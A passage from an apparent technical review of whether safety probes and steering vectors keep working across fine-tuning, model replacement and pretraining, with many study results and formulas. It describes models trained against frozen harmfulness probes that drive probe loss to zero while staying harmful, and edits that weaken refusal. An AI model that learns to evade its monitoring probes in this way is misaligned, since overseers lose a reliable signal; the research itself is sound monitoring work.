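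With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 in every case, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers instead updated the probes after each training step, using the same labelled texts but the model's current activations. In the honesty experiment, the score on a test of whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The study also includes a version that fits new probes from scratch after every step, but its main results compare frozen probes with continuously updated ones.

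The models' answers became less harmful, but at most 1% of the answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken text. The training objective used the probe to penalise harmful activations but didn't describe a good answer. In the honesty experiment, the answers stayed coherent.

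New linear probes fitted after training still detected harmfulness and honesty. Their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 in the original models) and 0.98 to 0.99 for honesty (0.99 in the original models). The researchers take this as evidence against a rule that interpretability tools should never be used in training.

The result is encouraging but limited, because the main test used labelled texts from the same collection as the probes' training data, and for harmfulness, other models had written those texts. The test shows that the trained model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when processing other models' writing. A deployed probe has to classify the model's own answers, and training pushed the activations for those answers away from the patterns the probe detects. An evaluator therefore needs labelled examples of the new model's own behaviour, and shouldn't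 count a low score from a probe used in training as evidence of safety.

### Models pretrained from scratch

A frozen probe has no reason to work at all on a model with separate pretraining. Take a layer that multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and let $R$ be any rotation. A second model could store $Rh$ instead of $h$ and use $WR^\top$ instead of $W$. It would compute the same thing, because

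$$WR^\top (Rh) = Wh$$

Operations that treat each coordinate separately, such as normalisation, limit this freedom in real models. Two models that start from different random weights will still generally end up with different coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so the old probe would perform close to chance. The two models' activations may also have different numbers of coordinates.

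A map between the two activation spaces can solve this. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant vector. They paired a small and a large model from the same family, ran both on the same web text, and fitted one map in each direction:

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx P_\uparrow h_{\text{small}} + b_\uparrow, \qquad h_{\text{small}} \approx P_\downarrow h_{\text{large}} + b_\downarrow$$

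Training minimised the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty when mapping an activation up and back down didn't return the original. It needed no labels.

To use the small model's probe on the large model, one maps the large model's activation down and then applies the probe:

$$w \cdot (P_\downarrow h_{\text{large}} + b_\downarrow) + b = (P_\downarrow^\top w) \cdot h_{\text{large}} + (w \cdot b_\downarrow + b)$$

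The right-hand side is another linear probe, so the map adds no computation when the probe runs. Chen and colleagues tried this on two small Pythia models. Averaged over eight classification tasks, the transferred probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

The averages can hide failures for particular features. Chen and colleagues sorted SAE latents in GPT-2 into those that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, and those that respond to meaning. The structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while the ones for meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. This matters because most safety probes are about meaning.

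The maps also lose detail. When Chen and colleagues fed mapped activations from Gemma 2 2B into the upper layers of Gemma 2 9B, the next-token loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone. Mapping from 9B to 2B raised the loss less, from 2.52 to 2.73. All their model pairs came from one family and shared a tokenizer, and they fitted the maps on ordinary web text without chat templates.

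### Simple probes and rigid maps

Alpman and Altun tested harder cases, with 30 ordered pairs of chat models from four families. As described earlier, they fitted a rotation between each pair on 600 unlabelled sentences, and most of the probes' accuracy survived. They also compared two kinds of probe. One was the plain difference of class means, and the other was a logistic regression tuned to do well on the old model. These are the median AUCs on the new model, for the first 12 pairs and for 18 later pairs that included two more families:

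| Test set | Difference of means, first 12 / later 18 | Logistic regression, first 12 / later 18 |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA, true statements | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| MATH-500, hard problems | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Anthropic's hh-rlhf dialogues | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 |

The gap is larger when the threshold is set to flag 5% of XSTest's safe prompts. At that threshold, the transferred difference of means flagged 81% of the unsafe prompts and the transferred logistic regression flagged 51%. A difference of means computed on the new model flagged 86%.

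To find out why the crude probe did better, Alpman and Altun moved gradually between it and the Fisher discriminant, which tilts away from noisy directions. They used

$$w(\gamma) = \Big[(1-\gamma)\,\Sigma + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{d}\, I\Big]^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/d$ its average variance per coordinate, and $I$ the identity matrix. At $\gamma = 0$ this is the Fisher discriminant, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is the difference of means. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 1 in the first 12 pairs raised the transferred AUC from 0.87 to 0.97 on XSTest and from 0.60 to 0.82 on TruthfulQA.

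The discriminant gets much of its accuracy from directions in which the activations vary little. Those directions matched poorly between models and were hard to estimate within one model, where two halves of the training data gave nearly unrelated probes at low $\gamma$. On TruthfulQA, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 1 slightly increased the AUC on the new model but lowered it from 0.93 to 0.87 on the old one. So the probe that works best on one model may transfer poorly to the next.

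The rule has exceptions. For prompt injections from an unfamiliar dataset, the logistic probe transferred better, at 0.84 compared with 0.78.

A closer match between the activations did not improve probe transfer either. Alpman and Altun tried ridge regression, which fits an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large weights, and several nonlinear maps. With 20,000 sentences, these maps explained 58% to 66% of the variance in held-out activations, compared with 41% for a rotation with the best overall scale, but the rotation still transferred probes best.

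An example shows how a good fit can spoil a probe. Suppose two models are identical, and their activations have one coordinate with variance 100 and another with variance 1. For a coordinate with variance $s^2$, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ multiplies the value by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the factors are 0.91 and 0.09. The map still explains about 98% of the variance, because the second coordinate contributes so little of it. But a probe that weighted both coordinates equally now gives the second about a tenth of the first's weight, which turns its direction by 39°. Restricting the map to a rotation prevents this distortion, because a rotation can't shrink one coordinate more than another.

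Something similar happened in the real models. Ridge regression shrank weights along the quarter of directions with the least variance about seven times as much as along the quarter with the most. Almost 40% of the squared length of the probe for hard maths problems lay outside the highest-variance quarter.

The choice of text for fitting the map mattered more than a closer fit. Replacing the 600 encyclopedia-style sentences with a mix of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the difference-of-means probe's AUC on the unfamiliar prompt injections from 0.78 to 0.89. Averaging probes from several old models also helped a little.

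Moving a probe again each time the model is replaced is riskier than moving it once. Alpman and Altun tested chains of two maps, from a first model to a second and then to a third. On five tasks, the median chain kept 96% to 99.9% of the above-chance AUC of a direct transfer, but the worst chain kept only 47%. All 30 model pairs come from the same six models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so they provide fewer than 30 independent tests.

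### What to check at each new checkpoint

The basic check is for the developer to run the probe on the same labelled cases at every new checkpoint. These cases should resemble the ones the probe is used on in practice. In 12 tests by Duan, probes on the model's answers lost 0.082 AUC after fine-tuning, while probes on the prompts lost 0.030, so testing on prompts alone could have missed most of the loss.

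The test set also has to be large enough to show a decline. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases and an AUC near 0.9, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±0.04, so a loss of 0.05 is hard to detect. Using the same cases each time helps, because the scores before and after then share much of that error. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes more data. At a rate of 1%, a hundred benign prompts produce one false alarm on average, so it takes a thousand or more prompts to tell 1% from 2%.

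The threshold needs a separate check, since Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate can rise many times over while the AUC stays the same. Benign prompts from another dataset are unsuitable for this check. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of such prompts, but at that threshold transferred probes flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts and probes trained on the new model flagged 27%. Most of the increase therefore came from the choice of prompts rather than the transfer.

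A refitted probe then helps to find the cause of any loss:

| Frozen probe's AUC | Refitted probe's AUC | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged, but more or fewer false alarms | unchanged | the scores have shifted or spread out | reset the threshold |
| lower | unchanged | the direction has moved, or noise has grown along the old one | use the refitted probe, or map the activations back |
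| lower | lower | the information is harder to recover, or the labels no longer fit the model | check the labels, then try other layers and positions |
| unchanged | higher | the new model separates the cases better | use the refitted probe |

Refitting a probe requires the original labelled texts. If they are gone, a map can repair the old probe after fine-tuning too. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through a model before and after an update, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 combinations of model, update, property and layer, 111 needed repair, and mapping repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC,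 and the best maps restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. This method requires the developer to keep the old model, or at least its activations on a fixed set of prompts.

A developer with many probes may not be able to check them all at once. In Duan's tests, which included quantisation as well as fine-tuning, the share of cases that lost at least 0.05 AUC was 57% for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Duan also trained a model to predict the losses from information available before the update, such as the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For a type of update that was not in its training data, its ranking of the losses had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup of past averages.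 For a language model that was not in its training data, it was hardly better than the lookup, at 0.67 compared with 0.64. Its predictions can help a developer decide which probes to test first, but the probes still need to be tested.

Labels that depend on the model's behaviour, such as whether it will solve a problem, also need to be collected again when the model changes. For the reasoning version of OLMo 3, Liu and colleagues needed 112 hours to collect the answers for their labels and 2.6 hours to train the probe.

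## Do steering vectors still steer after further training?

A steering vector made on one model may not work on a further-trained version, even if that version passes every probe check. The vector works only if the later layers still respond about as strongly as before to changes in the activations along its direction.

### Why steering is usually the stricter test

Let $m(h)$ be the margin by which the later layers favour the wanted answer, given an activation $h$. For a small push along a steering vector $v$,

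$$m(h + \alpha v) \approx m(h) + \alpha\, g \cdot v$$

where $g$, the gradient of $m$, is the direction in which the margin rises fastest. Suppose that $v = (1, 0)$ and $g = (2, 0)$, so each unit of push adds 2 to the margin. If further training changes only the later layers and $g$ becomes $(0, 2)$, the same push adds nothing. A probe along $(1, 0)$ scores exactly as before, because its score doesn't depend on $g$.

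A steering vector's effect also depends on the size of the activations it is added to. Later layers usually rescale each activation to a standard size before using it, so a vector of length 10 has roughly half as much influence on an activation of length 100 as on one of length 50.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* includes a case where a direction was readable but steering along it didn't change the model's answers. In a reward-trained model that never answered truthfully when dealing with a rival, a linear direction separated true from false perfectly. Steering along it at four strengths, up to 8.6% of the typical activation's length, produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength. But the rate of truthful answers was already zero without steering, so the margin for a truthful answer may have been far below the point where the answer changes. Steering could have raised that margin,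 say from −10 to −7, without changing any answers.

Part of the reason probes steer poorly is that they use directions that have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effect on later computation. Median probe accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering improved substantially.

Models can also respond better to steering as pretraining continues. Ravulapalli and Chadha took cases where a Pythia model had matched a name to the wrong task and steered the model towards the right task. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end of pretraining. They made new vectors at each checkpoint, sometimes at a different layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether old vectors keep working.

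Post-training can also strengthen a model's response to steering. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a word's category. Instruction tuning raised their average steering score by 0.21 in Llama, 0.09 in Gemma and 0.07 in Mistral. Many of these vectors worked even where applying the model's own output weights to the activation did not reveal the answer, so steering is not always a stricter test than readout.

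### Steering is unreliable even on one model

Researchers usually make steering vectors with contrastive activation addition. They show the model a question with two possible answers, append each answer in turn, and average the difference between the activations over many questions. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery et al., 2023) introduced the method and reported that vectors from the Llama 2 base model could also steer its chat version. This was an early sign that steering vectors survive post-training.

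In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 40 datasets in two chat models. They steered at seven strengths and measured how fast the preference for the wanted answer rose with strength. In several datasets, the preference fell instead for almost half of the inputs. The vectors also worked better when the wanted answer had a particular label, such as "B" or "Yes", although they had balanced the labels in the data.

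This makes failed transfers hard to interpret. Suppose a vector raises the margin by 1 on 55% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 45%, for an average of +0.1. If the split becomes even on a successor model, the average effect falls to zero, but only one input in twenty has switched direction. A transfer test therefore needs the old vector's results on the old model and a new vector's results on the new one.

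In Du and colleagues' refusal experiment, the final chat model could be steered with its own refusal direction but mostly not with the base model's, so the problem was a failure of transfer.

A change in prompt format may also cause losses that look like effects of post-training. Tan and colleagues extracted vectors under one system or user prompt and applied them under another. The vectors mostly still worked, but less well on average, and they worked better when the model's unsteered behaviour was similar under both prompts. Moving a vector from a base model to a chat model usually changes both the prompt format and the unsteered behaviour.

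### Persona vectors from early in pretraining

The longest test of persistence comes from Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They made vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. At each one, the model continued descriptions of a character with the trait and of a character with the opposite trait, and the difference between the average activations gave the vector. They then steered the final base model and three post-trained versions with

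$$h \to h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of the steered model's own activations. The push is thus always the same fraction of the activation, even when activations grow during training.

Usable steering vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the fully post-trained model. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had larger effects. DPO weakened the model's response to steering the most, particularly for evil and sycophancy, while the final reinforcement-learning stage changed it little.

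Steering gave only partial control, though. In the final base model, the standard evil vector raised the average evil score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100. The change had a standard deviation of 26.5 across answers, so a minority of answers probably changed a lot and most hardly at all. The transfer also partly failed in a second model, Apertus 8B. Evil vectors made before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the chat version, although most of the impoliteness and sycophancy vectors still worked.

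The earliest OLMo vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Vectors for evil made from descriptions, dialogues and stories also had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each steered the model in all three kinds of text. Several quite different directions can evidently produce the same trait.

Steering vectors can also point in similar directions and still fail to steer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors for related prompts in a Qwen 3.5 model had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour. Measuring the angle between an old and a new steering vector is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the old one still steers.

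### Vectors trained to improve mathematics

A steering vector can also be trained directly rather than extracted from activations. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues froze a model's weights, added a vector initialized to zero at every layer, and trained only those vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% for training all the weights.

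They then moved the vectors between related models. The model that supplied the vectors is the donor, and the model that received them is the recipient. They report the share of the recipient's possible gain that the donor's vectors achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{accuracy with donor's vectors} - \text{accuracy with none}}{\text{accuracy with own vectors} - \text{accuracy with none}}$$

A share of 1 means the borrowed vectors worked as well as the recipient's own, and a negative share means they lowered accuracy. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

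| Donor → recipient | No vectors | Donor's vectors | Own vectors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base → chat | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base → chat | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base → chat | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat → base | 0.5 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat → base | 12.0 | 20.8 | 36.4 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat → base | 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 0.28 |
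| Qwen2.5-7B, base → maths | 14.3 | 23.4 | 42.8 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths → base | 12.0 | 30.0 | 36.4 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat → maths | 14.3 | 15.8 | 42.8 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths → chat | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 | −0.34 |

The four remaining pairs, between the 1.5B maths model and its relatives, had shares of 0.21 to 0.36.

Vectors seem to transfer better from base to chat than from chat to base, but expressing each gain as a share of what the target model gains from its own vectors exaggerates the difference. The Qwen 7B chat model could gain only 3.1 points from its own vectors, so a share of 0.55 is 1.7 points. In the opposite direction, a share of 0.36 is 8.7 points. The worst result in the table, −0.34, is a loss of one point.

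The Llama result also depends on the chat template. For the table, the researchers gave both Llama models the same plain conversation format. When they instead gave the chat model a template with special markers, its accuracy was 11.8% without steering, 11.7% with the base model's vectors and 26.1% with the chat model's own vectors.

Part of what these vectors transfer may be a better way of starting an answer, or less randomness, rather than skill at mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained at the last layer alone mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. Always picking the most probable token instead of sampling raised the untrained model's accuracy from 14.3% to 24.8%.

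### Reasoning vectors after more reinforcement learning

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extracted a vector from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that makes the model reflect less. They then used the vector unchanged, at the same layer and strength, in two models that other developers had made from that model with further reinforcement learning. One of the two, Nemotron, is a ProRL model.

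An earlier method, SEAL, collects activations wherever words such as "wait" suggest reflection. Zhuang and colleagues restarted the model ten times from each of 541 such places. In 93.3% of cases, the behaviour recurred in fewer than eight of the ten attempts. They built their vector from the remaining 36 places and removed some variation related to the question's subject. These are accuracies on 500 mathematics problems:

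| Model | Unsteered | SEAL vector | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

The SEAL vector gained only 2.6 points on DeepScaleR, which by itself would have suggested weak transfer. The cleaner vector gained 8.6 points on the same model, so much of the apparent loss came from how the SEAL vector was made. We can't calculate what share of the steering effect was retained, because the researchers didn't extract vectors from the two recipient models.

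The gains may not reflect better reasoning. The test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, and steering made them 23% to 35% shorter, so more of them may have finished within the limit. This matters less for whether steering vectors survive further training, because the shortening itself transferred.

### Steering built into the weights

Developers can also build steering into a model before training it further. To strengthen a direction $d$ of length 1, they change each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream to

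$$W' = W + a\,d d^\top W$$

which multiplies whatever the matrix writes along $d$ by $1 + a$. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this with a direction for brevity in five chat models. The edit cut the average answer to prompts asking for a brief summary from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens.

After reinforcement learning from a reward model, the answers averaged 59.4 tokens. Unsteered models with the same training averaged 95.9, so the reward training alone doesn't explain the short answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was 68.6 tokens. Three models kept the whole effect or more, one kept 29% of it, and one returned to its original length.

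Fine-tuning barely reversed the edit itself in any model. It also barely reversed an edit that weakened refusal, even though supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal behavior. Glass and colleagues conclude that training counteracted the edits without reversing them, which a check of the weights alone would have missed.

### Trained vectors and extracted vectors

In November 2026, the largest comparison of trained and extracted vectors covered 18 models and nine behaviours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained one constant vector per layer for each behaviour. They compared these with the best of three extracted vectors: a difference of means, the main direction of variation among the same differences, and a vector taken from prompts with worked examples. The scores measure how well the answers followed the target behaviour,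 where 1 is perfect:

| Behaviours | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Four traits, such as answering in a given language or persona | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Three transformations, such as copying the input | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Two arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| All nine | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The formula at the start of this section suggests why. Training a steering vector adjusts $v$ to increase $g \cdot v$, the effect on the later layers, whereas extracting one finds where activations differ without using $g$.

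These results support one part of the claim that post-training only amplifies existing directions and count against another. A constant vector is the same for every input, so the frozen model must do all the computation that differs between inputs, such as finding the last word of a sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to work similarly. When Gröger and colleagues replaced everything a LoRA adapter added with its average over inputs, the adapter kept 86% of its gain on the nine behaviours.

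But the useful directions were hard to find. An auditor who tried the three standard methods on the original model would often have wrongly concluded that no single steering vector could produce the behaviour. If extracted vectors fail to produce a behaviour in the original model, that is therefore weak evidence that post-training created something new.

A trained vector that works doesn't prove that the model reused a pretrained feature, either. The cipher and the lookup table were arbitrary, so the models could not have learned them in pretraining. Training stored the rule in the vectors, and the models supplied only the ability to apply it. Fourteen of the 18 models were already chat models, and the behaviours were narrow, so the comparison is better evidence about light fine-tuning than about full post-training.

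Extracted vectors do better in some cases. Gupta and colleagues subtracted a Llama base model's average activation from that of its fine-tuned successor and added the difference to the base model at a single layer. This raised the rate at which the base model followed a user's wrong hint from 0.18 to between 0.87 and 0.88. A vector computed entirely from the base model, by putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the prompt, raised the rate to between 0.53 and 0.62. So a direction the base model already used in conversations could produce about half or more of the effect.

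In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), steering a base model along an existing direction raised how often it relied on the supplied text from 46.7% to 58.4% of cases. DPO raised it to 75.9%, so steering recovered 40% of DPO's gain. The remaining 60% could come from other existing directions, from changes that depend on the input, or from something new.

### What to re-tune on a new checkpoint

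The layer is the easiest setting to carry over. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer was nearly the same for many datasets within a model, so sweeping the layers for one or two behaviours may be enough to check the choice on a successor model.

A steering vector's strength needs more care when the vector is reused on a successor model. Gröger and colleagues' trained vectors kept at least 90% of their gain when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained length, and at least half between 0.61 and 1.86 times. If the successor's activations are 40% longer and the vector is unchanged, its strength relative to the activations falls to about 0.71 times what it was, which is below the 90% range. Scaling the vector by the new model's activation length, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did, corrects this.

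Rotating a trained vector reduces its gain about as much as shortening it to the length that remains along the original direction. The vectors kept 90% of their gain when turned by up to 34° and half when turned by up to 50°, which leaves 83% and 64% of their length along the original direction. Shortening them to 80% and 61% of their length reduced the gain by the same amounts. Steering more strongly might therefore offset a moderate rotation. But when the researchers turned one trait's vector towards another's, the limits fell to 13° and 26°, presumably because steering then also produced the other trait.

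Stronger steering helps only up to a point. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) took a Qwen3-8B checkpoint that had been trained with reinforcement learning and steered it towards the style of the model's thinking mode. Accuracy rose from 47.2% to 54.5% at strength 0.5 and 55.3% at strength 1, then fell at strength 1.5.

Side effects can also limit how strongly a developer can steer. In the context-grounding study, steering strongly enough to recover 40% of DPO's gain changed the model's other predictions too much. The strongest setting that passed every check recovered 35%. A developer should also test cases the model already gets right. At step 8,000 of Pythia-1.4B's pretraining, steering towards the answer chosen by a probe corrected 56 of 298 errors, but it also made enough correct answers wrong that overall accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8%. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream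 Linear Steering* suggests one reason for such damage. In its medical models, 88% of the extracted signal overlapped with computation that the task needed.

The developer can find out whether the old vector or steering in general has failed by comparing the old vector on the new checkpoint with a newly extracted vector and a random vector of the same length. This involves tuning the strength of each vector on prompts kept out of the comparison. If the new vector works and the old one doesn't, the direction has changed. If neither works, a trained vector is worth trying before concluding that steering can't produce the behaviour.
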